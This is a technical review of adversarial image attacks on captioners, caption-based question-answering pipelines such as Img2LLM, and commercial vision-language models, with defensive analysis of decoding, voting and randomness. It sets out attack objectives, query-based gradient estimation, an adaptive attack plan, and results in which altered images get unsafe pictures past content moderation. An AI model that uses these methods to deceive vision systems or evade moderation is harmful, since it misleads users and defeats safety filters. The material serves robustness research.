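In 2019, Chaturvedi and Garain made captioners describe things that weren't there by altering a photograph to match the features of another image. They used one photograph of a tray of food and matched it to 1,000 other images in turn. Show-and-Tell gave the altered photograph exactly the same caption as the other image 57% of the time, and Show-Attend-and-Tell did so 50% of the time. The attack took about eight seconds per image, while Show-and-Fool took almost three minutes. They also attacked a trained visual question answering model, with a success rate of 73%. A single altered image worked for several questions, which would suit an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask.

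Attacking only the encoder makes the changes to the image more visible. Going by the signal-to-noise ratios that Chaturvedi and Garain report, Show-and-Fool typically changed a colour value by less than one level out of 255, while the encoder attack on the same captioner changed it by about 16. An attack on the whole captioner can also exploit weaknesses in the decoder, and can stop as soon as the captioner produces the caption the attacker wants.

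*Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) presents its method as the first to attack a captioner through its encoder alone, although *Mimic and Fool* preceded it. The method uses a separately trained generator network to produce the perturbations. With the smallest perturbation, the altered image got exactly the target picture's caption in 32–39% of cases, depending on the captioner. With the largest, which let colour values change by more than 30 levels, it did so in 64–67%.

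They also counted captions that merely resembled the target, which raised the best results to 90–95%. This standard is too loose for question answering. For the target "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground", they counted "a dog that is laying down on ground" as a success. That caption omits the bottle, so a user who asked about the bottle would not have been misled.

An attack's success depends on which part of the encoder it targets. Chen and colleagues had tried ordinary attacks on the image classifier that Show-and-Tell uses as its encoder. These always made it misclassify the image, but at most 35% of the captions contained even one word related to the false class. The decoder uses only features from an earlier layer, not the class label, and Aafaq and colleagues changed those features.

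The same reasoning explains where encoder attacks fail. Chaturvedi and Garain took the 1,000 images they had made for Show-and-Tell and gave them to Show-Attend-and-Tell, which used a different encoder. Show-Attend-and-Tell produced only 15 different captions, all suitable for a tray of food. An encoder attack carries over to other decoders, but only if the victim uses the attacker's encoder or one similar enough for the attacker's to serve as a surrogate.

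### Fooling the encoder is not quite enough

In practice the features never match perfectly, and decoders respond differently to the remaining error. *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, November 2026) examines this by attacking CLIP, an encoder that places images and texts in one shared space so that a picture lies near its description. The attacker needs no target photograph and instead moves the image towards a text such as "A photo of a" followed by the chosen class.

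CLIP keeps images and texts in separate regions of this space, however. An image that moves straight towards a text may end up where no ordinary image lies. GapAttack therefore maximizes

$$\langle f(x+\delta),v\rangle+\lambda\,\langle v-f(x+\delta),\hat g\rangle$$

within a budget of 32/255. Here $v$ is the position of the target text, and $\hat g$ is the direction from the average image to the average text. The first term measures how close the altered image is to the target. The second lowers the total if the image drifts towards the text region, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda=0.5$, an image with a closeness of 0.55 that has drifted 0.4 towards the texts scores 0.35, leaving out a constant. One with a closeness of 0.50 and a drift of 0.1 scores 0.45, so the attack prefers it.

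Sawai and Zhou tested the altered images on two versions of ClipCap, a captioner that passes CLIP's output through a small trained network to the language model GPT-2. The versions were trained on different caption collections, and the attack used neither version. It succeeded on 57.4% of images with one and 64.9% with the other. Without the second term, the rates were 44.0% and 55.7%. CLIP assigned every altered image to the chosen class, but the attack still failed on more than a third of the images with each captioner.

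An attack counted as a success if the chosen class was among the ten, out of 1,000, that best fitted the caption, so a successful caption need not name the chosen object. Captions of unaltered images met this standard about 2% of the time, so the effect is real. The attack could also change each pixel by up to 32/255, four times the common limit of 8/255.

It is unclear why the second term helps. Sawai and Zhou found that even a captioner trained only on CLIP's text positions was easier to fool when the altered image stayed on the image side (72.0% against 57.4%). This counts against the obvious explanation, that decoders work best on the kind of input they learned from, which for ClipCap is images. The term also raised the best success rate with a second encoder, ImageBind, from 48% to 56%. Compressing the altered images as JPEGs lowered that rate to 35%.

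Two studies of models with trained connectors also suggest that the encoder is the weak part. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, disrupted the encoder's attention with a budget of 8/255 and without a target caption, and BLIP-2 produced unrelated descriptions. Malik and colleagues computed attacks through all of LLaVA and concluded that the damage still came mainly through the visual features.

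### From one false caption to many false examples

Img2LLM takes possible answers from its captions and generates a question for each, so one false caption can produce several false examples. The question generator has no access to the image and treats the caption as true.

In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows a man in a red shirt at a bar, but an attacker makes BLIP write "a man in a red shirt cooking at a stove".

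| Extracted answer | Question the generator might write | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| a stove | where is a man in a red shirt cooking? | The answer and the premise |
| cooking | what is a man in a red shirt doing at a stove? | The answer and the premise |
| a man | who is cooking at a stove? | The premise |
| red | what color shirt is the man at the stove wearing? | The premise |

Even the true answers support the false scene, because the questions assume it. If the user asks for the man's profession, the language model has four examples suggesting that he is a cook, all derived from one sentence.

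Suppose 60 of the 100 captions now describe a kitchen and 40 still describe a bar. "A stove" and "cooking" will rank high among the 30 most frequent answers, but "a bar" will probably make the list too, and the prompt will then contain conflicting answers. An attacker who wants a reliable result has to suppress the true captions as well as add false ones. The attacker may not need to control all 30 examples, though. In tests by Guo and colleagues without captions in the prompt, the system scored 40.9% on OK-VQA with 10 question-answer pairs and 40.6% with 50, so a few pairs seem to provide most of the benefit.

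One of these systems' failures shows how a question's wording can affect the answer without any attack. The photograph shows a man on a horse, and the user asks what kind of sporting event it is. One caption includes the phrase "a soccer game". From the captions, the generator produces a question about the colour of a flag "at a football game", with "red" as the answer. The language model then answers "football", a word that appears in none of the captions printed for this image, and the benchmark marks it wrong.

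Guo and colleagues also tried replacing the question generator with fixed templates such as "What item is this in this picture?" These questions contain no details about the scene, so a false caption could affect only the answers. Using them lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on OK-VQA and 3.7 points on VQAv2.

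## Can an attack succeed without access to the system?

An attacker may lack the weights of the captioner and its encoder, because the captioner is private or because the attacker doesn't know which one the system uses. Two kinds of attack are still possible. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose weights are public, and hopes that it also works on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target and uses the outputs to work out which changes help.

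Zhao and colleagues tried both on Img2LLM, which they call Img2Prompt. They also attacked BLIP, the captioner that Img2LLM uses, three trained-connector models, and UniDiffuser, which turns images into text and text into images. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and paired each with a COCO caption picked at random. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, they tried to make each system describe the scene in the caption instead of the photograph.

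### Two ways to transfer and one to query

The first transfer attack moves the image towards the target text. It needs a surrogate such as CLIP, whose image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$ share one space. If $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ the altered version and $c$ the target text, the attacker uses PGD to solve

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} f(x')^\top g(c)$$

The product grows as the image gets closer to the text.

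The second attack turns the target text into a picture with an image generator $h$, in this case Stable Diffusion, and moves the photograph towards that picture:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} f(x')^\top f(h(c))$$

The first attack looks far stronger on the surrogate itself. With BLIP's encoders as the surrogate, photographs altered by the first attack had a similarity of 0.679 to their target texts. Those altered by the second reached 0.277, close to the 0.286 of the generated pictures of the target scenes. Yet the first attack transferred worse to every victim. Zhao and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would mean that the attack exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other models don't share. GapAttack's second term, which keeps an image out of the text region of CLIP's space, deals with a similar problem.

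The query attack works on the victim's answer. If $p(x',q)$ is the answer to question $q$, its similarity to the target text is

$$S(x')=g(p(x',q))^\top g(c)$$

The attacker can calculate $S$ from the words of the answer but can't differentiate through the victim. Instead, the attacker adds $N$ random noise patterns $\delta_n$ of strength $\sigma$ to the image, submits each version and estimates the gradient from the changes in $S$:

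$$\nabla S(x')\approx\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[S(x'+\sigma\delta_n)-S(x')\big]\,\delta_n$$

Suppose the current answer has a similarity of 0.47 to the target. One noise pattern raises this to 0.50 and another lowers it to 0.46. At one pixel, the first pattern has the value 1 and the second has 0.5. Multiplying each value by its pattern's change in similarity and adding the results gives 0.03 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the attack makes that pixel slightly brighter.

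The query attack started from the image produced by the second transfer attack. It took eight steps with 100 noisy versions each, or about 800 queries per image. At its usual settings, Img2LLM would generate about 80,000 captions to answer them. The noise changed about a third of the colour values in each noisy version by more than eight levels, although the final image had to stay within the budget. Strong noise probably helps because small changes often leave a pipeline's answer the same. The question was always "what is the content of this image?", which also helps because a description, unlike a one-word answer, can shift gradually towards the target.

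### What happened to Img2LLM

The table gives the similarity between the victims' answers and the target texts, averaged over five CLIP text encoders.

| Victim | Kind of system | Unaltered image | Moved towards text | Moved towards generated picture | Queries added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Captioner | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| Img2LLM | Caption pipeline | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
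| UniDiffuser | Joint image-text generator | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | Trained-connector model | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Trained-connector model | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA | Trained-connector model | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

(The scores of BLIP and BLIP-2 for the first attack are identical with all five encoders, which may be a copying error.)

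The 0.461 for Img2LLM is the baseline similarity that an attack has to beat, not a 46% success rate. It comes from unattacked images and unrelated targets, because CLIP's text encoders give even unrelated sentences a similarity well above zero. The baseline ranges from 0.350 to 0.515 depending on the encoder. Zhao and colleagues mention a high success rate in their abstract, but this comparison contains only similarities.

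The transfer attacks barely affected Img2LLM, raising its score by only 0.009 and 0.015 over the baseline. Queries then added 0.315, far more than for any other victim, and brought Img2LLM's answers closer to the target than those of any trained-connector model. The final score was at least 0.31 above the baseline with each of the five encoders, which suggests that the query attack did not merely fit the one text encoder it used to maximize similarity.

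The low transfer scores don't show that Img2LLM's answers stayed correct, because they measure similarity to the target. An attack can erase a picture's true content without introducing the target, and the scores would hardly change.

For the query result, the attack and the test used the same question, so it is unclear whether an image prepared this way would also mislead Img2LLM on a different question, such as the colour of a jacket. Zhao and colleagues show longer conversations with MiniGPT-4 in which the false scene persists. In one, the model describes a computer-generated picture of a fish as a person riding a skateboard, and when asked where the person is likely to be, it suggests a skate park. These are selected examples, though, and MiniGPT-4 uses a trained connector.

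The queries' success is also surprising, because an image of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368 colour values, and 100 random patterns give only a crude estimate of a gradient that size. Img2LLM's answers also vary from run to run, which should make the estimate worse. The paper doesn't explain why queries helped most on this system.

### Why did transfer work on BLIP but not on Img2LLM?

The second transfer attack raised BLIP's score to 0.755, and one might expect BLIP's false descriptions to pass straight into Img2LLM's answers.

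The choice of surrogate could explain the difference between the BLIP and Img2LLM scores. Zhao and colleagues name CLIP and BLIP as surrogates but don't say which they used against which victim. If they attacked BLIP with images computed on BLIP's own encoder, they had part of the victim's weights, and the score of 0.755 is not a black-box result. If they then used CLIP against Img2LLM, the two scores come from attacks of very different difficulty. This explanation also fits UniDiffuser, the only other victim to reach 0.7 by transfer alone, because it uses one of CLIP's public encoders.

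LLaVA does not convert images into text, yet the second transfer attack raised its score by only 0.012. Transfer attacks can therefore fail even without a captioning step, which is further evidence against attributing their failure to that step.

If the surrogate was the same for both victims, something inside Img2LLM must have weakened the attack. Img2LLM captions only 20 patches at a time and samples its captions at random, which might also make the attack less reliable. The BLIP inside it may be a different version from the one that Zhao and colleagues attacked separately. The form of the answers is a less convincing explanation. A short answer would score low against a full sentence even if it named the right object, but the 0.791 score shows that Img2LLM can produce answers close to the target.

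The study doesn't establish that captions protect a system against transfer attacks. To settle the question, someone would have to give the same altered images to BLIP, to BLIP with only the selected patches, and to the whole pipeline.

### The relevance map moves too

Zhao and colleagues also compared the relevance maps that Img2LLM uses to choose its patches, before and after an attack. In one example, the picture shows a teddy bear on a skateboard, and the target text describes a black and white bird in snow. When asked what the teddy bear is playing in the middle of the road, Img2LLM produces a map that highlights the skateboard in the original picture but irrelevant background in the altered one. When they used the target text as the question, the map of the altered picture resembled that of the generated bird picture.

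The map moved in these examples even though none of the three objectives includes it and the attacker didn't know the question about the teddy bear. This is probably because the map depends on the same kind of image features that the attack changes.

The shift may do little harm in itself, since Img2LLM works almost as well without patch selection. The evidence for the shift is also limited to a few pictures, and Zhao and colleagues warn that GradCAM, the technique used to make the maps, has known limitations.

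### Transfer with several surrogates

*Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on Img2LLM by transfer alone, with four CLIP encoders as surrogates. The method, AdvDiffVLM, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. The attack adds some noise to the photograph, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. At every step, it also changes the image to increase its similarity to a picture of the target, as measured by the four encoders. If the similarity changes quickly for one encoder, the method gives that encoder less weight, so that the image doesn't fit one surrogate at the expense of the others.

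The researchers asked Img2LLM the same question that Zhao and colleagues had asked. They counted an attack as successful if the answer included the main object of the target. The table shows the success rates on Img2LLM with no defence and after DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

| Attack | No defence | After DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
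| AdvDiffVLM | 43.8% | 10.5% |
| SIA-CWA, the strongest rival without a defence | 40.6% | 1.5% |
| AdvDiffuser, an earlier diffusion attack | 14.8% | 2.8% |
| Plain attack on all four encoders | 4.5% | 0.0% |

On images purified with DiffPure, AdvDiffVLM succeeded 10.5% of the time, compared with 0 to 2.8% for all its rivals. Without this defence, the best rival did almost as well as AdvDiffVLM. AdvDiffVLM may withstand DiffPure better because a diffusion model generates its images.

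Both leading attacks changed the images more than Zhao and colleagues allowed. SIA-CWA could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, and AdvDiffVLM has no limit per pixel. The definition of success is also generous. In one example that Guo, Pang and colleagues present as a success, the target was "A man holding two plates of food while smiling", and Img2LLM described a man holding an apple and a basket with a crab inside.

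Even so, these results show that an attack can transfer to a caption pipeline without any queries, and they support the surrogate explanation. AdvDiffVLM raised Img2LLM's similarity to the target from 0.529 to only 0.540 with one CLIP encoder as the surrogate, but to 0.652 with four encoders and otherwise the usual settings. UniDiffuser itself uses that single encoder, and attacking it with that surrogate alone raised the similarity from 0.477 to 0.698. Img2LLM was still harder to fool than the other systems. Without a defence, AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 91.2% of images with LLaVA, 66.7% with BLIP-2 and 58.6% with MiniGPT-4.

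The success rates also help interpret the earlier similarity scores, because both studies report results from the same CLIP text encoder. On Img2LLM, the plain attack succeeded 4.5% of the time with a similarity of 0.530, and AdvDiffVLM succeeded 43.8% of the time with a similarity of 0.652. On LLaVA, AdvDiffVLM succeeded 91.2% of the time with a similarity of 0.721. The second transfer attack of Zhao and colleagues scored 0.529 on Img2LLM, and their query attack scored 0.828. Their transfer attack therefore probably succeeded a few percent of the time and their query attack most of the time, though this comparison is rough because the images and budgets differ.

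### Newer attacks on commercial models

Most recent work on transfer attacks concerns commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. These models take the image directly rather than through a caption pipeline, and their makers don't publish the details of how it reaches the language model. The results show how much transfer attacks have improved, but not how they would affect a system like Img2LLM.

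Older methods hardly work on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried the transfer attack of Zhao and colleagues on these models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It succeeded at most 2% of the time, as did AdvDiffVLM. Their own method, M-Attack, succeeded on 95% of images with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5.

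M-Attack differs from the earlier attacks mainly in that, before each update, it crops the image at random, keeping at least half of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. It then moves the crop's features towards those of the target picture. Because the perturbation has to work for many different crops, it ends up containing recognizable details of the target instead of something close to uniform noise. M-Attack also averages over three CLIP encoders. With only one, its success rate fell by about 40%.

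An attack counted as a success if a language model gave the victim's descriptions of the altered image and the target picture a similarity score above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter test required the description to contain every keyword for the target, and only 13% of GPT-4o's descriptions met it.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the threshold to 0.5 and tested ten newer commercial models. Their method, 0-Attack, uses the same three surrogates as M-Attack. Earlier attacks compare images only by the output of an encoder's last layer, but 0-Attack uses several late layers because these can resemble the victim's layers more closely. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates during the attack and penalizes perturbations that work much better on one surrogate than on another.

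With a budget of 16/255, 0-Attack succeeded on 77.1% of images on average, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack. Its rates were 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Reducing the budget to 8/255, the limit that Zhao and colleagues had used, lowered the average over six of the models from 81.4% to 47.7%.

The false scene also affected answers to specific questions. Nie and colleagues altered 300 photographs from VQAv2 without using the questions, and average accuracy on six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. The language model in Plug-and-Play VQA scored much higher than 16.1% without any description of the image. This suggests that a false scene can lower accuracy more than having no description, although the models and questions differ.

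One of two further tests on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was content moderation, in which the models had to decide whether a picture was unsafe. The share of unsafe pictures they detected fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models described some violent pictures as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen.

The other test varied how much the models reasoned before they answered. More reasoning did not reliably protect either model. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 64% of images without reasoning and on 70% with high effort. The six-point rise could be chance, but there is no sign that reasoning helped. Li, Zhao and colleagues had found much the same a year earlier, with success rates of 94% on the reasoning model o1 and 95% on GPT-4o. They suggest that models with and without reasoning have similar vision components and that the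 reasoning takes place only in text. If so, more reasoning should not reliably protect a caption pipeline with a text-only reasoner either.

### What this means for today's captioners

Several studies have attacked the kind of vision-language models that recent pipelines use as captioners. 0-Attack, for example, succeeded on 88.3% of images with Qwen3-VL-8B.

Li, Yang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how inaccurate captions become when the attacker isn't aiming for a specific wrong caption. Their Modality Alignment Breaking Attack uses one CLIP encoder as its surrogate and a budget of 16/255. It pushes the image away from its correct caption and weakens the features that most distinguish one part of the image from another. A small module stands in for the victim's connector, whose weights the attacker doesn't have. The researchers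 trained this module on the same part of COCO that their test images came from, which may have made the attack look stronger than it would on new images.

The attack lowered the similarity between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions and human captions from 80.5 to 26.9 out of 100, as rated by GPT-4o. RAPID uses this model as its captioner, so a text-only reasoner relying on it would have received captions of this quality. Li, Yang and colleagues reran the second transfer attack of Zhao and colleagues, which lowered the score only to 62.3.

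The attack harmed captions more than answers to questions. On 5,162 VQAv2 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 52.4%. Among commercial models, GPT-5 fell from 80.9% to 62.2%, Claude 4.5 from 72.4% to 61.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 79.7% to 57.9%. Averaged over seven open models, accuracy fell 14 points on yes-or-no questions, 23 on questions about numbers and 29 on all other questions. These losses are smaller than those from 0-Attack, which fits the idea that planting a false scene does more damage than erasing the true one. But 0-Attack used three surrogates instead of one and ten times as many steps, which could also explain the difference.

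Li, Yang and colleagues found that a bigger language model hardly helped when the vision encoder stayed the same. Under attack, the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL gave similarly poor captions. Versions of another model family, InternVL3, with a much larger vision encoder did better. These are trained-connector models, but the likely reason also applies to caption pipelines, because in both designs the language model works from whatever the vision component supplies. The main attraction of a caption pipeline is that its frozen language model can be replaced with a stronger one, but doing so would therefore do little to stop an attack on the captioner.

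## Does the way captions are decoded and selected make an attack harder?

A stronger language model does little to stop an attack on the captioner. The decoding strategy, which turns the captioner's word probabilities into a sentence, might do more, and so might the rule for choosing which captions reach the prompt.

### What each decoding strategy demands of an attacker

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, so the attacker needs each word of the false caption to rank first, by any margin.

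Beam search keeps several partial sentences and outputs the one with the highest total probability. Suppose a caption can start with "man" (0.6) or "dog" (0.4), and the best continuations have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "man" and produces a sentence with probability 0.30, while beam search finds the "dog" sentence, with probability 0.36. The attacker therefore has to make the whole false sentence more probable than the other candidates.

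Sampling picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling considers only the k most probable words, and nucleus sampling only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. A false word may not be picked even if it is the most probable, so the attacker must give it most of the probability.

If an attacker gives each word of a ten-word false caption a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always produces the caption, because each word is the most likely at its position. Plain sampling picks all ten words with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35% of the time. If the attacker raises each word's probability to 0.99, this rises to about 90%. The table also gives the accuracy that Tiong and colleagues measured for Plug-and-Play VQA with each strategy on unaltered VQAv2 images, using 100 captions per image.

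| Decoding strategy | Caption appears, at 0.9 per word | Caption appears, at 0.99 per word | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Always | Always | Not reported |
| Beam search | Always | Always | 55.3% |
| Plain sampling | 35% | 90% | 60.0% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 35% or more | 90% or more | 62.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 35–58% | Always | 60.7% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Always | Always | 61.3% |

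Beam search always produces the false caption because any other sentence contains a word with a probability of at most 0.1, so the whole sentence's probability can't exceed 0.1. (This ignores the length adjustments in some versions.) Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 also always produces the false caption, because each false word fills the permitted set by itself. Random decoding therefore doesn't always make an attack harder, and a small change in p can determine whether it does.

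When sampling makes an attack less reliable, an attacker can compensate by giving each target word a larger lead over its rivals, though this seems to make the attack more visible. In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues stopped raising a word's score once it was 1 above that of its nearest rival. If there is only one serious rival, this lead gives the word a probability of 0.73, and plain sampling would produce the ten-word caption only about 4% of the time. A lead of 5 raises the word's probability to 0.993 and the caption's to about 94%. More rivals would lower both figures. When Chen and colleagues increased the required lead from 1 to 5 in their transfer experiments, with the trade-off constant at 10, the average size of the perturbation rose from 3.3 to 7.8.

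An attacker rarely needs the captioner to produce an exact sentence. For the altered stop sign, the three top-ranked captions all describe a brown teddy bear on a bed, and differ only in details such as "laying" or "sitting". Individual details are less reliable: when Chen and colleagues planted "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" in a picture of a cake, the second caption left out the cat and the third left out the frisbee. An attacker who wants to mislead a user about one object would therefore do better to target the word for that object.

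### A vote among a hundred captions

A pipeline that samples many captions could use the answer that most of them support. Suppose there are two rival answers, one true and one false, and each caption independently supports the false one with probability $q$. With 100 captions, the false answer wins a majority with probability

$$P=\sum_{j=51}^{100}\binom{100}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{100-j}$$

The table gives this probability for 100 captions and for smaller numbers. A tie counts as a failure for the attacker.

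| Number of captions | False answer in 40% of captions | False answer in 60% of captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 17% | 63% |
| 100 | 2% | 97% |

When the system chooses an answer by majority vote over its captions, the attacker aims to get the false answer into more than half of them. Using more captions helps the defender if the false answer is in the minority, but helps the attacker if it is in the majority.

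The 2% estimate of how often an attack succeeds is too low, because it assumes that captions of the same altered image are independent. The captioner samples the words afresh each time, but every caption comes from the same pixels. If the perturbation makes the captioner treat the picture as a kitchen, it does so for all 100 captions.

Suppose an attack makes every caption false for 40% of images and has no effect on the rest. Across all images, 40% of captions are false, as in the table, but the false answer wins the vote on 40% of images instead of 2%. Generating more captions per image would not change this. A study of voting would therefore have to report the share of false captions for each image. Captions from several unrelated captioners might share fewer errors, but Img2LLM uses only one captioner.

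### Img2LLM's selection steps

Img2LLM captions random image patches and filters the captions. It then puts both the most frequent answers and the captions containing the rarest answers into the prompt, rather than selecting by vote. Guo and colleagues designed these steps to improve accuracy and tested them only on unaltered images.

Img2LLM's random choice of patches should help most against a small visible pattern. CaptionFool altered 7 of 577 patches. If Img2LLM drew the 20 patches for each caption uniformly, only about 22% of captions would include an altered one. But Img2LLM favours patches that are relevant to the question, and CaptionFool alters the patches that attract the most attention, so the share could be much higher. Random selection should help less against a perturbation spread over the whole image, because it affects any 20 patches.

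It also matters whether patches are drawn before or after encoding. An image encoder mixes information between patches, which is why the method behind CaptionFool searches for influential patches in an early layer. If a pipeline encodes the whole picture before drawing patches, the features of an untouched patch may already contain information from the altered ones. Removing the undrawn patches before encoding would be safer, though the captioner might then capture less of the scene.

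If an attack also changes the match scores, the match filter can turn a minority of false captions into a majority. Suppose 60 captions are true and 40 are false, and the filter rejects 60% of the true captions but only 10% of the false ones. That leaves 24 true and 36 false, so the false share rises from 40% to 60%. If the filter instead rejected half of the false captions and none of the true ones, the false share would fall to 25%. The filter also compares each caption only with the patches that the captioner used, so it can't detect a conflict with the rest of the image. Comparing captions with other patches might expose a local attack, but not one that covers the whole image.

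Selecting the most frequent answers protects less against an attack than a vote would. Img2LLM has room for 30 answers, so it can include a false one that would lose a vote. No published test shows how conflicting examples affect the language model's answer.

The order of captions and question-answer pairs in the prompt may make an attack harder. Img2LLM lists all the captions first, then all the question-answer pairs. When Guo and colleagues instead put each pair directly after its caption, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. They suspect that the language model then reads only one caption before it answers. If they are right, a single false caption would do more harm in that layout than in Img2LLM's.

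Including captions with the rarest answers is the step most vulnerable to attack. If each caption has a 1% chance of mentioning a false object, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 captions will mention it. A vote would exclude the object because so few captions mention it, but this step favours it for the same reason.

A defender could change most of these steps with little loss of accuracy. The table gives accuracy on unaltered OK-VQA images. The first row comes from Plug-and-Play VQA and the others from Img2LLM.

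| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Draw patches uniformly instead of by relevance | 34.1% | 32.4% |
| Draw 10 patches instead of 20 | 41.8% | 41.2% |
| Remove the match filter | 41.8% | 40.6% |
| Choose question-answer pairs at random | 41.8% | 40.5% |
| Choose captions at random instead of by rarity | 41.8% | 41.3% |

The last change looks like the best tradeoff, since it loses half a point and removes the advantage of rare false captions. Choosing the pairs at random looks like a poor tradeoff, because it would remove whatever protection frequency provides. The benefits of these changes under attack are still guesses.

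### Does randomness only hide the gradients?

Random captions may protect a system only by denying standard attacks a usable gradient. If so, they will stop only attackers who don't adapt.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested this objection by comparing three randomised defences for image classifiers with versions that used the same random numbers every time. Two were about as robust without fresh randomness. The third, the denoising defence DiffPure, classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. With three patterns it did as well as with fresh noise. Most of the protection therefore came from the denoising or, in one of the other defences, from averaging over several noisy copies. By analogy, if a hundred captions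 protect a pipeline, that may be because they cover more of the picture, which they would also do with fixed random numbers.

Fresh randomness also gives a persistent attacker more chances to succeed. If a system answers correctly with probability $p$ each time, it answers correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. A pipeline that is right 95% of the time about an altered image has a 40% chance of at least one wrong answer in ten tries. The attacker doesn't have to make these tries, since ten visitors may ask about an image on a public web page. A pipeline with fixed random numbers would give all ten the same answer to the same question.

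*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a similar effect in jailbreaks of text-only models, based on rerunning 160 harmful prompts on Llama 2 models with different decoding settings. The success rate of a single try hardly changed for the 13-billion-parameter chat model, but for the 7-billion-parameter one it rose with the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At higher temperatures, more prompts had some chance of working, so an attacker who could pick the best of many tries succeeded very often.

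Random word choice can even make a caption pipeline easier to attack with gradients. Take the earlier case of a small change to the image that raises the probability of "dress" from 0.4 to 0.45 but leaves "shirt" ahead. A greedily decoded caption stays the same, but with sampling, the share of captions that mention a dress rises from 40% to 45%. Let $R(c)$ be 1 if caption $c$ contains the false detail and 0 if it doesn't. Under plain sampling, the gradient of the probability that a caption contains it is

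$$\nabla_x \Pr(R=1)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c\mid x)}\big[R(c)\,\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x)\big]$$

An attacker with the captioner's weights can estimate how changing each pixel affects the chance that a caption contains the false detail. To do this, the attacker samples captions, keeps those with the detail, and computes how each pixel affects their log-probabilities. The method doesn't require a fixed target sentence. It works badly if the false detail almost never appears, so the attacker might start with an ordinary targeted attack and switch to this method later. With top-k sampling the estimate is only approximate, because words enter and leave the permitted set abruptly as the image changes.

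An adaptive attacker on Img2LLM would combine this with an average over patch draws and a term that raises the match scores of false captions. The attacker would aim for a high share of false captions over many fresh draws. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns defenders not to rely on a huge number of possible random choices, since an image that works for a moderate number of them often works for the rest. It also recommends fixing the random choices and attacking again. If the attack still fails, either the attack is weak or something other than randomness is protecting the system. If it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls.

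Randomness has worked better against attackers who can only send queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that adding random noise to a classifier's internal features made such attacks less successful, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Attackers could weaken the defence by sending each image five or ten times and averaging the outputs, but it still helped. Repeating each query ten times would raise the query attack on Img2LLM from about 800 queries per image to about 8,000. However, that attack worked well without repetition, so Img2LLM's own randomness was evidently not enough to stop it.

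### Experiments that vary the decoding strategy

Searches in several wordings found no experiment that varies how a caption pipeline decodes its captions under attack and measures the effect on a VQA benchmark. The closest match is *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, in which Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) attacked BLIP-2, a trained-connector model, while it wrote captions. They aimed to waste computing time by making the captions as long as possible. With full access to the model, they lowered the probability of the marker that ends a caption and made the other words less predictable. The table gives the average caption length in tokens (words or word pieces), with a maximum of 512.

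| Decoding strategy | COCO, unaltered | COCO, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8 | 324 | 8 | 352 |
| Beam search | 10 | 437 | 9 | 470 |
| Top-k sampling | 8 | 293 | 8 | 373 |
| Nucleus sampling | 9 | 227 | 8 | 251 |

The attack worked with every decoding strategy, though nucleus sampling reduced its effect by about 30% compared with greedy decoding. Top-k sampling, which Img2LLM uses, made little consistent difference. With nucleus sampling on COCO, captions from BLIP, the captioner in Img2LLM, went from 10 tokens to 319. Thirty captions of that length would not fit into the 2,048 tokens that Img2LLM's language model accepts, but a pipeline can easily cap the length. Making a caption long is also a different task from making it false in a chosen way, because a long caption doesn't have to contain any particular word.

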